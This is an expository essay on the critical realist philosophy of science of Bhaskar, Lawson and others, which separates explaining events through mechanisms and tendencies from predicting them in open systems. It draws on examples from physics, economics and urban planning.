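# Mechanisms as tendencies in open systems: the critical realist separation of explanation from prediction

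## Mechanisms, tendencies and open systems

Critical realism is a philosophy of science that the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar (1944–2014) began to set out in the 1970s and that Tony Lawson, a Cambridge economist, later brought into economics. Critical realists think that successful scientists find out about mechanisms, meaning whatever in the world produces events. They also think that outside the laboratory several mechanisms nearly always act together, so a person who understands one of them perfectly may still have little idea what will happen next. Bhaskar and Lawson concluded that a science can explain events well without having been able to predict them.

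Lawson uses the example of an autumn leaf. Gravity acts on the leaf throughout its fall, just as it acts on a falling stone. But the leaf does not follow a simple path, because air resistance slows and tips it, and the wind may carry it into the next garden.

Physicists have found even the general problem of falling sheets hard. According to Live Science's *New Study*, a news report on research into how leaves fall, James Maxwell considered the motion of playing cards in 1853. About a century and a half later, the researcher Wang and a graduate student, Umberto Pesavento, needed two weeks of computer time to model the movements and forces. A falling sheet rises at some points on its way down, and its exact path depends on complicated motions of the air. Wang could explain all this but could not predict where that year's leaves would land. Physics covers the air as well as the leaf, but nobody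 has a simple rule for the path or knows every gust in advance.

### Powers, tendencies and regularities

In critical realism, a mechanism is whatever about a thing or arrangement produces effects. Gravity, a drug's action on the body and competition between firms are all mechanisms. A causal power is what a thing can do because of its structure, whether or not it is doing it. Fleetwood (2001), in *Causal Laws, Functional Relations and Tendencies*, gives the example of an aeroplane, which has the power to fly even while it sits in a hangar. A leaf, being thin and light, has the power to glide even when it lies flat on the lawn.

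A tendency is a power that is operating, though other causes may alter or prevent its usual effect. Gravity pulls on a leaf all summer, for example, but the stalk holds it up, so the leaf tends to fall for months without falling. Fleetwood writes that a mechanism "does not always bring about certain effects, but it always tends to". He compares a tendency to a force, by which he means the push itself, whatever its result.

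Most people use "tend" differently from critical realists. Someone who says that wages tend to rise may be describing a trend. Someone who says that firms tend to cut jobs when wages go up may mean that they usually do, or that they would if nothing else changed. Fleetwood, following Lawson, objects that all these readings concern outcomes. "Leaves tend to land near their own tree" is a claim about where leaves end up, which a person could check by measuring. "Gravity tends to pull leaves straight down" is a tendency claim in the critical realist sense, and it remains true even while a leaf is rising.

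(Critical realists do not all use these words alike. Fleetwood himself later came to treat "power" and "tendency" as synonyms. It seems worth keeping them apart, because an aeroplane in a hangar and an aeroplane struggling against a headwind are in different situations.)

An event regularity is a pattern of the form "whenever X, then Y". The law of gravity does not describe falling leaves if it is written this way, because a loose leaf does not drop straight down, gaining 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. Nancy Cartwright, an American philosopher of science, argued more generally in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* that people sometimes look down on biology because its laws have exceptions, but the laws of physics have exceptions too and are not even approximately true.

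In a tall glass tube with the air pumped out, the leaf falls as fast as a coin. A fall from height h takes √(2h/g), where g is 9.8 m/s², so a fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds. It takes that long on every trial, so "whenever X, then Y" holds inside the tube.

Bhaskar calls a situation in which an event regularity holds, like the one in the tube, a closed system. An open system is one in which no such regularity holds, usually because several mechanisms act at once, as with the leaf outdoors, or because things change internally, as when people learn from experience and behave differently. The experimenter used the vacuum pump to produce closure, the state of being a closed system.

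A system can be closed even if individual cases vary. In *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*, Fleetwood also counts systems with patterns of the form "whenever X, then on average Y" as closed. In radioactive decay, for example, a sample that starts with N₀ nuclei has close to N₀e^(−λt) left after time t, where λ is a constant for the substance, although nobody can say when a particular nucleus will decay. Ordinary statistical forecasting needs a similarly stable average. Fleetwood treats rougher patterns, which hold only sometimes, as signs of an open system. Lawson calls them demi-regularities, and they are central to his case for explaining the economy without forecasting it.

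### What "open" does not mean

Critical realists use "open system" and "closed system" differently from physicists. In thermodynamics, a closed system exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings, and an open system exchanges both. Fleetwood says the critical realist conception concerns only regularities and irregularities among events, not systems. He quotes Lawson, for whom "system" refers only to the conditions under which a pattern has taken hold.

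A system need not be isolated from outside influences to be closed, in the sense that one event regularly follows another. Heat and light pass through the glass of the evacuated tube, yet the leaf inside still falls predictably. In *Glossary*, a primer on Bhaskar's terms, Irwin warns that isolating a system does not necessarily close it either, because a counteracting cause may be inside it. He gives the example of a switch that operates only if a Geiger counter shows an even number at a set time. If such a switch controlled a trapdoor with a ball on it, the ball would not always drop at that time, even if the whole device were sealed in a box.

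If open and closed systems are defined by whether events occur regularly, the claim that regularities occur only in closed systems is true by definition and tells us nothing about the world. The substantive claim is that closed systems are rare, especially in social life. Fleetwood accepts that this is ultimately an empirical question, but he supports the claim only briefly. He argues that refuting alleged regularities one by one would never end, invites critics to produce regularities that have lasted beyond a restricted stretch of time and place, and cites his own doubts about the evidence for labour supply and demand curves. These points put some pressure on his critics but fall far short of a survey of the evidence.

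### Hume, Hempel and the three levels

Bhaskar was arguing against an older account of causes. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that nobody ever perceives a power in things or a necessary link between them. People see one sort of event following another, and their notion of cause and effect is only that of "certain objects, which have been always conjoin'd together". In the twentieth century, Carl Hempel built a theory of explanation on laws that describe such regularities. In the version he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. By Ohm's law, for example, the current in a wire equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so 12 volts and 6 ohms must give 2 amps. A student who does this sum after reading the meter has explained the reading, and one who does it beforehand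 has predicted it. Because only the timing differs, Hempel held that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the laws and conditions in time. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. If it is right, a person who can account for a leaf's path afterwards, but could not have predicted it even with the same information, has not fully explained it.

Bhaskar's reply starts by distinguishing three levels. The empirical is what people experience. The actual is what happens, whether or not anyone notices. The real includes both, along with the mechanisms that produce what happens. If a leaf falls at night in an empty wood, its fall belongs to the actual although nobody experienced it. Gravity also pulls on a leaf still attached to its twig, and that pull belongs to the real even though the leaf has not fallen.

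Hume's account leaves out the bottom level, that of mechanisms. If a cause is only one event regularly following another, then a gravitational pull that produces no fall is not a cause of anything, and a law that fails outside the laboratory is not a law there. Bhaskar calls this reduction of laws to patterns of events "actualism". His main argument against it starts from the fact that scientists need experiments. An experimenter who pumps the air out of the tube produces a pattern of events, in which the leaf always falls as fast as the coin, but she does not produce the law of gravity. Bhaskar concludes that the law is not the pattern but describes a tendency, which is also at work outdoors.

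The leaf's path is still not a matter of pure chance. As Irwin explains, Bhaskar accepts that every event has a cause. He denies both that events of one type must always lead to events of another type and that a caused event was bound to happen, since something else could have intervened between the cause and its effect. A leaf that comes loose at noon may be heading for the lawn until a gust diverts it.

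### Three kinds of statement

Much of the argument about mechanisms and prediction goes wrong because people move between different kinds of claim without noticing. Suppose Maria is at dinner with friends and someone is about to offer her coffee.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency claim | Caffeine tends to keep people awake. | Caffeine does not push people towards wakefulness. |
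| Conditional forecast | If Maria drinks two cups, she will be awake at midnight. | She drinks two cups and is asleep at midnight. |
| Unconditional forecast | Maria will be awake at midnight. | She is asleep at midnight, whatever she drank. |

If Maria drinks the two cups and is asleep by eleven, both forecasts are wrong. The claim about caffeine can still be true, because she may have been up since five that morning, with the caffeine working against a very strong need for sleep. The unconditional forecast can also come true without caffeine, if Maria refuses the coffee but a neighbour's party keeps her awake.

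Each step down the table requires more knowledge. The conditional forecast requires knowing what else will be acting on Maria that evening and how strongly. The unconditional forecast also requires knowing whether she will drink the coffee. Both forecasts can be given as probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she will be awake at midnight if she drinks the coffee, a 30% chance if she does not, and a 50% chance that she drinks it. The overall chance that she will be awake is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%.

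The claim about caffeine does not provide any of the three numbers in that sum, or even guarantee that the 80% should be higher than the 30%. If Maria drinks coffee only on nights when she is exhausted, she may well be awake at midnight less often on those nights than on others, even though the caffeine has its usual effect every time.

The phrase "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*) blurs the difference between a tendency and a conditional forecast. Fleetwood insists that "caffeine keeps Maria awake, other things being equal" does not state a tendency, though many people would think it does. On his account, a mechanism pushes towards its effect whether or not something interferes. "If nothing else affects her sleep, she will be awake at midnight" is a conditional forecast, and its condition hardly ever holds outside a sleep laboratory.

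### The question and the parties to it

The dispute is over which of the claims in that table can be supported by knowledge of a mechanism in an open system. Bhaskar held that such knowledge supports claims about tendencies, but should not be expected to yield predictions where other mechanisms can interfere. Lawson applied this view to economics, where he thinks closed systems are very rare and forecasting is the wrong aim. Some critical realists accept most of this but allow limited predictions where conditions stay steady for a time.

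John Stuart Mill also thought of causal laws as tendencies, and Cartwright has developed the related idea of capacities, the stable contributions that causes carry from one setting to another. Thinkers in this tradition give more weight than critical realists do to how causes combine. If each cause makes a stable contribution, someone who knows the rule for adding the contributions together should sometimes be able to predict the joint result.

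The answer matters for artificial intelligence because people who discuss it often infer outcomes from mechanisms. They start from how developers train a model, or from competition between the companies that build models, and predict what the models or companies will do.

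## Lawson's case for explaining the economy without forecasting it

Tony Lawson, who trained in mathematics, mainly criticizes academic economists for insisting on mathematical methods. In *Economics and Reality* (1997) and *Reorienting Economics* (2003), he argues that these methods work only where events follow one another regularly, and that they rarely work in economics because such regularities are rare in society. He thinks economists should look for the mechanisms behind events and stop treating forecasts as the aim of their science.

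Lawson opposes what he calls deductivism, which explains events by deducing them from event regularities. Suppose an economist finds that a bakery's daily sales follow the equation q = 200 − 40p, where p is the price of a loaf in pounds. At £2 a loaf the bakery sells 120 loaves, and at £2.50 it sells 100. The economist can use the equation to account for last month's sales or to forecast next month's, much as Hempel's student can use Ohm's law before or after reading the meter. But the equation doesn't include events such as a supermarket opening across the road or customers going off white bread, and either would make 200 and 40 the wrong numbers.

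### Why regularities are rare in society

A regularity is sure to appear when an unchanging mechanism acts on its own, as gravity does on the leaf in the evacuated tube. In *Really Reorienting Modern Economics*, Lawson (2010) argues that these conditions are rare in society. Markets, firms, governments and households depend on one another for what they are, just as there can be no landlord without a tenant, so nobody can study one of them alone. People also alter social arrangements by using them. English exists only because people speak and write it, and in doing so they slowly change it. Lawson thinks that universities, towns and financial markets exist and change in the same way.

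Lawson says that even in the natural sciences, most known regularities come from laboratories. The main exception is the solar system, where the planets move so regularly that thinkers from Laplace onwards came to expect similar patterns everywhere. Lawson believes many social scientists still expect them.

Free choice is another part of Lawson's argument. Lewis (2011), defending Lawson against the economist Gerry Steele in *On the Merits of Critical Realism and the "Ontological Turn" in Economics*, argues that a person who really chooses to do Y in circumstances X could have done something else in the same circumstances, so nothing guarantees that people in X will always do Y. Lewis holds that people can still plan, because they know about rules and institutions. A tenant with a two-year lease has a good idea of what she will pay next spring, even though her landlord might break the agreement.

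Lawson also appeals to the record of econometricians, the economists who fit statistical models to data. He says that, by their own standards, they have in effect rejected almost every model they tested over the past fifty years. He gives no count, so readers have to rely on his knowledge of the field. The econometrician Edward Leamer did write in 1983 that hardly anyone took anyone else's data analysis seriously. But Lawson himself remarks that econometricians try so many versions of a model before publishing one that their tests mean little. Such poor practice could produce many failures even in an economy full of regularities.

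Lawson accepts that closed systems can occur in society. He mentions rush-hour traffic in big cities, and the demand for heating at certain hours in very cold places, as cases where one mechanism may dominate the others so much that it behaves almost as if it acted alone. Lawson (2009), in *Contemporary economics and the crisis*, also allows that a regularity could arise by accident, from many changing causes that happen to combine in a steady way. He is pessimistic about the modellers' chances but happy for them to keep trying. His conclusion about forecasting therefore depends on his judgement that lasting regularities are too uncommon for economists to organise a whole discipline around them.

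### Rough patterns and surprising contrasts

Social life still has many demi-regularities, which are rough patterns that hold in a limited region or period. In *Economics and Reality*, Lawson notes, for example, that women look after children more often than men do, and that average unemployment in the western industrial countries was higher in the 1990s than in the 1960s. He takes such a pattern as a sign that some mechanism has been strong enough to have a visible effect despite the others, though not everywhere or all the time. This makes the pattern a good place to start looking for a cause, but a poor basis for a forecast, because one cannot tell from the pattern alone when another mechanism will obscure it.

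Lawson infers causes from patterns by contrastive explanation, in which the investigator asks why X happened rather than Y, where Y is what there was good reason to expect. Morgan and Patomäki (2017), in *Contrast explanation in economics*, trace the idea to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel, who developed versions of it around 1980. They describe Lawson's version as a substitute for controlled experiments.

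Kuorikoski and Ylikoski discuss one of Lawson's examples, about crops, in *How to Be Critical and Realist about Economics*. Suppose a farmer has several plots of wheat that, as far as she knows, have the same soil, seed, weather and treatment. She expects them to yield about the same, but one yields 9 tonnes a hectare and the others yield 7.

Probably nobody could fully explain the 9 tonnes, since that would mean accounting for sunshine, plant genetics, insects and much else. The farmer asks only why this plot yielded 9 tonnes rather than 7, so she can ignore anything that affected all the plots alike. If s stands for everything the plots share and w for whatever differs, the gap between two plots is f(s, w₁) − f(s, w₂). She can look for w without knowing the function f or listing what is in s. If the only difference she can find is that the good plot lies beside a river, a candidate mechanism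 is that river water seeps into the soil and reaches the roots.

She then works out what else should be true if she is right. Yields should fall with distance from the river, and the gap should be smaller in a wet year. If instead somebody had fertilised one patch twice, the edge of the good patch should follow the tractor's tracks. Lawson advises preferring the hypothesis that accounts for the most contrasts.

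An experimenter makes this comparison deliberately, by watering one plot and leaving another dry. The farmer compares plots that already differ in this way, and she can identify the river's effect while every other mechanism operates as usual. She still doesn't know how many tonnes either plot will yield next year.

This works only if the plots differ in just one relevant way. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski point out that economists hardly ever find such cases, since two countries, or two markets for used cars, will differ in many ways. They also note that the farmer needs the counterfactual claim that the good plot would have yielded less if it had been further from the river. To claim this, she must believe that yield depends reliably on water. So even a contrastive explanation requires some stability in how one thing depends on another, though a link that lasts for one season on one farm may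 be enough.

### Britain's slow productivity growth

Lawson's main worked example is the long decline of British industry relative to its competitors. The contrast is between slow productivity growth in Britain and faster growth in comparable industrial countries. If two countries start with the same output per worker, and it grows at 2% a year in one and 4% in the other, the faster one is over 60% ahead after 25 years. By comparing countries, Lawson can set aside whatever they had in common, such as the technology available to all of them.

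Lawson's explanation, published with Andrew Kilpatrick in 1980, concerns the way workers bargained. Hodgson (2002) gives a critical account of it in *Some Claims Made for Critical Realism in Economics*. British unions were strong, and collective bargaining was much more decentralised than elsewhere. Managers who wanted to bring in a new machine or reorganise jobs therefore had to deal with well-organised local groups, some of which might lose by the change. Edwards (2006), in *Industrial Relations and Critical Realism*, mentions the old demarcation rules about which trades could do which jobs, and notes that workers defend such rules when managers challenge them. In Kilpatrick and Lawson's account, resistance delayed changes or made them less profitable, and the losses accumulated.

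This claim describes a tendency, so local bargaining could slow the spread of new methods in general even if a particular factory modernised quickly. Lawson also wants an explanation to cover how the structure itself survives over time, and he believes this one does.

Lawson relies heavily on a 1983 study by G. Bernard Stafford, who worked out what would follow if each of the competing theories were true and checked whether it did. According to Lawson, Stafford attributed at least part of Britain's slow growth to its decentralised bargaining. Hodgson objects that "at least part" is a weak conclusion. Something can be partly responsible for a decline without being its main cause.

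Other writers have blamed low investment in manufacturing, the divide between industry and the financiers of the City of London, unskilled managers, or rigid economic and political institutions. Each of these may also distinguish Britain from its competitors, so comparing countries cannot show which one is responsible. Similarly, if the farmer's best plot had a river beside it, better soil and a different kind of seed, the farmer could not tell which of them raised the yield.

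Lawson tries to rule out bad management with a further contrast. If British managers were simply less capable, he argues, then managers from overseas should often have achieved notably better results in Britain. Hodgson replies that, by the same reasoning, if workers were to blame, workers from overseas should have been more accommodating and British workers who emigrated should have gone on resisting. He thinks both tests are weak because people's behaviour depends on the institutions around them. This seems right. Lawson's test counts against the view that British managers were personally incompetent. But Bernard Elbaum and William Lazonick had already argued in 1986 that the managers failed because of the rigid institutions they worked in, and managers from overseas would have faced the same ones.

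The harder problem is how to weigh causes that may all have been at work. Hodgson gives the example of unemployment. Laziness is a real cause of some people being out of work, but it is a bad general theory of unemployment because it cannot explain why unemployment jumps in a recession. Lawson accepts that other explanations of the British decline may complement his own, but gives little guidance on how to compare their importance.

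Edwards, who studies industrial relations, thinks that Lawson's account is not critical realist enough and that workplace research could supply a richer one. He describes studies of teamwork in which one company introduced the same ideas in several countries and got quite different results. If the results of local bargaining vary in the same way, its effect on productivity will have depended partly on what managers did, and it may not be possible to separate the two influences cleanly. On this evidence, local bargaining plausibly slowed productivity growth in Britain, but Lawson has not shown that it was the main cause. Comparing more similar cases would help, for instance plants of one firm that had the same machines but different bargaining arrangements.

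### The 2008 crisis and the purpose of policy

Lawson thought the main failing of mainstream economics was that it explains little about the economy, whether or not there is a crisis. He thought the many people who blamed economists for failing to predict the 2008 financial crisis were making the wrong criticism.

Lawson's own account of the crisis starts from debt. As long as people trust a debtor, the debtor's promise to pay has value and can be traded almost like money. But nothing in such a system stops borrowing from growing beyond what debtors can repay, which may happen because lenders and borrowers are too optimistic or because conditions change after the loan. Lawson says that credit expanded massively over about twenty-five years, after governments had liberalised financial markets, and that the crisis came when trust broke down. Someone could have understood all of this in 2006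 without knowing when, or whether, the collapse would come.

Some of Lawson's fellow critics of the mainstream were competing over who had best anticipated the crisis and its timing. He compares them to people at the races, where someone always backs the winner but nobody gets it right every time. The comparison is right about luck, since if a thousand commentators each name a year at random from the next twenty, about fifty of them will name the right one. It works less well against people who forecast in probabilities, because favourites win more often than outsiders and bookmakers make a living by judging how much more often.

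Lawson wants policy to change structures instead of trying to control events. A government that believed in a stable regularity between X and Y might set X at some level to get Y. Lawson thinks it should act more like engineers who build in earthquake zones, or people who prepare for new epidemics. They do not know exactly what will happen or when, but they understand the mechanisms well enough to put protections in place. Lawson says economists can likewise try to understand what makes a financial crisis more or less likely, and help prevent the conditions for one.

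This is sensible advice, but following it requires more than tendency claims. The engineer has to know that a braced building will survive a shock that would bring down an unbraced one, which is a conditional forecast. Someone who proposes a limit on bank lending has to believe that a crisis is less likely with the limit than without it. That does not follow from the claim that excessive credit tends to cause crises, because borrowers might go to lenders the limit does not cover. Another of Lawson's illustrations has a similar difficulty. He says that scientists may not be able to predict the path of each falling leaf, but that by discovering the mechanisms involved they have sent rockets to the moon. The people who launch the rockets have to predict their paths, and they can because so little interferes with a rocket in space.

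In 2008, David Colander and seven co-authors complained that economists had responded to the crisis by dropping their standard models and relying on common sense, which Colander's group considered a poor substitute for a model that could guide policy. Lawson objects that the group never considers whether formal modelling might itself be the problem. His objection may be fair, but a government choosing between two sets of bank rules still needs some way to judge what each would do.

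### Free choice and regular behaviour

Several critics think that Lawson underrates regularities. In *Realism, Regularities, and Prediction*, Cottrell (1998) objects that Lawson's argument for realism relies heavily on a notion of free will that Lawson takes for granted. Cottrell thinks Lawson's main conclusions survive this objection, but that regularities and prediction matter more in economics than Lawson allows. A conference paper on Lawson, *Causal explanation, intentionality and prediction* (2001), argues that free will need not make behaviour unpredictable.

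Free choice is not enough for Lawson's purposes. That people could have acted otherwise shows that a regularity might fail, but not that it often fails or that the average behaviour of a million people is unstable. Every driver in Britain could drive on the right tomorrow, but hardly any will. Lawson's own example of rush-hour traffic also involves thousands of people who are free to stay at home.

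Lawson can appeal to evidence instead. Lewis reports that he presents the lack of lasting social regularities as something economists have observed, and accepts that this finding is fallible. This is a better basis for his argument, but the argument then depends on how long regularities last and in which areas, which a general argument about choice cannot settle.

Steele claimed that the people who set motor premiums rely only on correlations between accidents and such things as a driver's age or engine size. Lewis replies that they use these correlations because they know of mechanisms behind them, and would ignore a correlation between accidents and the number of letters in a driver's name. He adds that even sensible regularities can break down. In the 1980s the insurance market Lloyd's of London almost went bankrupt after American courts made unexpectedly large awards to people harmed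 by asbestos. Lewis rightly offers this as evidence that the social world is open, but insurers had relied on such regularities, and made money from them, until the courts changed what a claim might cost.

### Mechanisms in mainstream models

Vromen (2004), in *Conjectural Revisionary Ontology*, argues that mainstream economists look for underlying mechanisms too. Milton Friedman, for instance, thought that firms behave as if they compared the cost of each extra unit with the revenue from it, whether or not anyone makes that comparison. At one point Friedman suggested that competition explains this, because it drives out firms that behave differently. The mathematics in his theory does not describe that mechanism, but he evidently believed in it.

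According to Vromen, Lawson replies that he never denied that mainstream economists believe in mechanisms. Lawson argues that their mathematical methods commit them, often without their noticing, to a world of event regularities that does not fit their own beliefs. Vromen answers that this is true only if "deductivism" is defined as relying on event regularities, because economists can insist on deducing everything from axioms and still hold that the axioms describe mechanisms.

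George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, which Lawson has discussed at length, shows what such a deduction looks like. Suppose that half the nearly new cars for sale are good, worth £10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad, worth £6,000. Buyers cannot tell which is which, so they will pay about £8,000. If the owners of good cars want at least £9,000, they keep them. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to £6,000. The deduction is strict, but it shows only what this mechanism would do if nothing else interfered. In a real market other things do interfere, such as the warranties some sellers offer.

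Lawson admires the explanation, which he treats as contrastive (why do nearly new cars cost so much less than new ones?), but he thinks the mathematics is unnecessary. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski agree with him about this paper but disagree about more complicated cases, where people cannot keep track of the consequences of their assumptions in ordinary language. They also defend starting with false simplifications, because economists can learn about a complicated system by finding out where a simple model of it fails.

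Vromen's view of what models are for seems stronger than Lawson's. A model can isolate a mechanism on paper, much as the vacuum pump does in the laboratory, and the economist who builds it need not believe that the world is like the model. Lawson's objection is much stronger against an economist who uses the model to forecast, since the forecast will be right only if little else interferes outside the model.

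Vromen also asks why anyone should trust Lawson's general picture of society more than the economic theories Lawson judges by it. He thinks that in defending the picture, Lawson either argues in a circle or claims more than anyone could prove. In his view, Lawson should treat the picture as a conjecture, build an economic theory on it and see how well the theory does.

### Econometrics as a search for causes

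Kevin Hoover, an American economist and philosopher, has defended econometrics on similar grounds. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski name him among those who brought home the point that economists look for the causes behind patterns in their data. His 1991 study of money and prices in the United States shows how an econometrician can do this. The two tend to rise together, but the pattern alone does not reveal whether money drives prices or prices drive money. The joint probability distribution of prices P and money M can be split up in either direction:

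f(P, M) = f(P | M) × f(M) = f(M | P) × f(P)

If money drives prices and the central bank changes the way it controls money, the behaviour of money, f(M), will change. Prices should go on responding to a given amount of money as they did before, so f(P | M) should stay the same, while f(P) and f(M | P) should both shift. If prices drive money instead, a shock to prices, such as a new system of price controls, should leave f(M | P) unchanged. Hoover looked for times when either money or prices were known to have been disturbed, and checked which terms held steady. He concluded that the evidence from 1950 to 1985 favoured the view that prices drove money.

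Hoover's econometrics differs from the kind Lawson attacks most often. Hoover learns about causes from the points where a regularity breaks down, and his comparison of the periods before and after a break resembles the farmer's comparison of her plots. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski make a similar point about economists who look for natural experiments and then use statistics to correct for the remaining differences between cases. They regard this as a more general form of the method Lawson recommends, one that needs mathematics.

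Lawson has some sympathy for such work. He approves of the cointegrated vector autoregression, a statistical technique for finding quantities that wander over time without drifting far apart, and he cites Hoover among its users. He likes that they explore the data and take social change seriously. But he points out that they still need some relation to endure, and he doubts that they will find many. Hoover's test has the same requirement, because it is uninformative if every term shifts at once. The disagreement is therefore about how often part of an economic system stays stable while the rest changes. Critical realists are also divided over this, and Paul Downward, for one, has defended some of the econometric techniques that Lawson rejects.

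## Critical realists who allow limited prediction

Some critical realists accept Bhaskar and Lawson's account of tendencies but think that social scientists can still make useful forecasts. They usually start their argument from everyday life. Andrew Sayer, a British social theorist, wrote in 1992 that all knowledge has to give people some expectations that come true, including about the results of their own actions. A woman who takes the 8.15 bus to work expects the bus to come, the office to be open and her employer to pay her at the end of the month. She is usually right about all three, though any of them could fail.

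Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish scholar of international relations, quotes Sayer's remark in *Praxis, Politics and the Future*. He points out that people always act with the future in mind, so a social science that could explain only the past would give them little help. He rejects Bhaskar's early claim of a radical asymmetry between explanation and prediction, which Bhaskar later softened. Sayer's point counts against the view that all social events are unpredictable, but it doesn't show how far ahead people can predict, since the woman at the bus stop may have no idea what her rent will be in five years.

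### Regularity on purpose

According to Patomäki, Berth Danermark and three co-authors thought that organisations can arrange people's activities in ways that produce some regularity, which makes the activities easier to predict and control. Their textbook *Explaining Society*, first published in Swedish in 1997, calls such arrangements "pseudo-closed systems". For example, a bus comes at 8.15 because a company makes sure that it does.

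This sort of closure differs from the laboratory sort, where the experimenter removes whatever would interfere. On a bus route, drivers fall ill, engines fail and roads flood, and the company responds by calling in another driver, sending a spare bus or changing the route. So a passenger who predicts that the bus will come is relying on the company's ability and wish to keep the service going. If the company goes bankrupt, a regularity that has lasted twenty years can end in a day.

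Some social regularities arise without anyone directing them. Patomäki mentions that schools help to reproduce a country's class structure, often blindly, and that markets regulate themselves almost mechanically through feedback. He contrasts these with deliberate regulation, for instance through laws and budgets.

Fleetwood sets some of these cases aside as "trivial closures", such as schools closing at the same time every day. Even if theorists find these regularities trivial, they have practical uses. A bus company, for example, needs to know when schools close to plan its afternoon service.

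### Degrees of openness

Some critical realists accept pseudo-closed systems but also say that social systems are always open and that nothing lies between open and closed. Jan Karlsson, who co-wrote *Explaining Society*, called this combination of claims contradictory in a 2011 article, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. He proposed that regularities come in degrees, from very weak ones to strong ones with few exceptions.

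Karlsson asks his readers to imagine a workplace with no regularities, where people's hours change every day, their tasks change constantly, their pay is never the same twice, and nobody stays with one employer for long. He doubts that any work would get done there, and concludes that real workplaces must be partly closed.

The Finnish methodologist Pertti Töttö had made a similar point in 2004. He thought that almost everything, even the solar system, is somewhere between absolutely open and absolutely closed.

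A system can also be open in one way and closed in another. The economist Andrew Mearman surveyed how economists use the word "open" and found that openness may lie in a thing itself, its mechanisms, the relations between those mechanisms or its boundary. Karlsson distinguishes outside interference from internal change. A jury kept in a hotel without newspapers or visitors is closed to the outside, but its members can still change one another's minds. A vending machine in a railway station stays the same inside, but anyone can jam or unplug it.

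Petter Næss, a Norwegian professor of planning, thinks both kinds of openness vary continuously. In *'Demi-regs', probabilism and partly closed systems* (2019), he argues for ranking systems by how open they are instead of classifying them as either open or closed. A forecaster could use such a ranking to see where to expect errors, and would watch the jurors in one case and the station in the other.

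### Where people live and how they travel

Næss's own field, town planning, is one where partial closure might make forecasts possible. In a 2004 article, he argued that governments would have little justification for intervening in markets if nobody could predict the likely consequences of different proposals. He and a colleague, Høyer, later described cities as pseudo-closed systems. According to *Interdisciplinarity, Sustainability and Critical Realism* (2009), a blog post about their paper, they thought planners could predict less than experimenters but more than people who study entirely open systems.

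Planners may need forecasts without being able to make good ones, so Næss has to show why a plan's consequences should be regular enough to forecast. He does this by describing a mechanism.

Næss (2015), in *Built environment, causality and travel*, starts from what he calls transport rationales, people's reasons for choosing where to go and how to get there. People want a good choice of jobs, shops and schools, but they also want to save time, money and effort. Næss finds that in several modern cities people care more about choice than closeness, up to a certain distance. A dental nurse may live next door to a dentist and still work across town because the practice next door has no vacancy. Most jobs and shops are usually in the inner city, so her daily travel depends more on how far she lives from the inner city than on how far she lives from the nearest local centre.

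This mechanism can strengthen itself. If more people live in outer suburbs and drive, fewer use the buses, and the service gets worse. Driving also comes to seem normal. Næss and his colleagues interviewed residents of the Copenhagen area and found that those in an outer suburb largely regarded driving as the normal way to travel, while many in the three most central areas regarded cycling that way.

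Other mechanisms work in the opposite direction. A dense city puts more shops within reach, which shortens trips, but people may then go to a better shop further away or go shopping more often. For this reason, Næss treats the effect of location as a tendency. He thinks the many tendencies together still produce a stable correlation between living in the suburbs and travelling far each day, though its strength varies from place to place.

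A planner might use this to compare two sites where a council could build 1,000 homes, one 5 km from the city centre and the other 20 km. Suppose the planner estimates from a survey of existing residents that a household living d kilometres from the centre travels T = 20 + d kilometres a day. (These numbers are invented.) Households at the inner site would travel 25 km a day on average and those at the outer site 40 km, so building at the outer site would produce 15,000 km more travel a day than building at the inner one.

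The planner can say very little about any one household, since some families hardly go out and others drive 100 km a day. But if households typically differ from the average by 30 km, independently of one another, the average for 1,000 of them should vary by only about 30/√1000, or roughly 1 km. Patomäki makes the general point that what is unpredictable at one scale may look almost like a law at a higher one.

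Averaging doesn't cancel out a change that affects everybody. If higher petrol prices halved all travel, the totals would be 12,500 km and 20,000 km, and both of the planner's forecasts would be badly wrong. But the outer site would still produce more travel than the inner one. Like Lawson's farmer comparing plots of wheat, the planner can ignore much of what the two sites have in common. Her ranking could be wrong only if something affected the sites differently, such as a large employer moving to the edge of the city.

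Næss and Arvid Strand argued in 2012 (PhilArchive) that nobody can predict exactly how much traffic in general will grow over twenty or thirty years, because too much of it depends on geopolitics and on political decisions that are still disputed. Choosing between two building sites requires much less knowledge.

### What the statistics need from the mechanism

Næss thinks that most researchers on travel pay far too much attention to statistical technique and too little to causes. In one review he cites, only two of 38 studies used methods designed to find the mechanisms behind the correlations. Another review judged interviews the least relevant of nine possible methods, because there are usually few interviewees and they misremember, want to seem consistent and want to look good. These worries are fair, but a researcher who doesn't know why people travel as they do can easily put the wrong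 variables into a regression.

Car ownership is his best example. Many researchers hold it constant to compare households that differ only in location. But people who move to an outer suburb often buy a car because they live there. If 6 of the 15 extra kilometres in the planner's example arise this way, a regression that holds car ownership constant would find a difference of only 9 km, and the planner would underestimate the effect of building further out. Næss admits that he controlled for car ownership in several of his earlier studies, though in most of them he also estimated the indirect effect of location through car ownership.

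A harder problem is that people choose where to live. Keen drivers may move to the suburbs and keen cyclists to the centre. If this fully explained the link between where people live and how they travel, building in the centre would only rearrange the drivers and cyclists, and total travel would stay the same. Næss replies that living in a place also shapes people's attitudes to travel. The Copenhagen interviews fit his view, but they would also fit if the cyclists had been keen before they moved. Researchers could learn more by following the same people before and after a move. Some have called for studies that follow people over time, but Næss says there are still few.

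Næss recommends combining interviews, which can reveal why people travel as they do, with statistics, which can show how much location affects travel across a whole city. This seems the right approach. It supports a rough conditional forecast that if the council builds at the outer site, its residents will probably travel more, as long as people's preferences don't change.

### Patomäki's scenarios

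Patomäki studies the future of world politics, where there is no large set of similar cases to average. In his approach, which he calls rational anticipation, the researcher explains how the present situation arose, identifies the structures at work in it and states the conditions under which they will continue to operate. She then describes several ways events could develop. He calls these scenarios and says they are not predictions.

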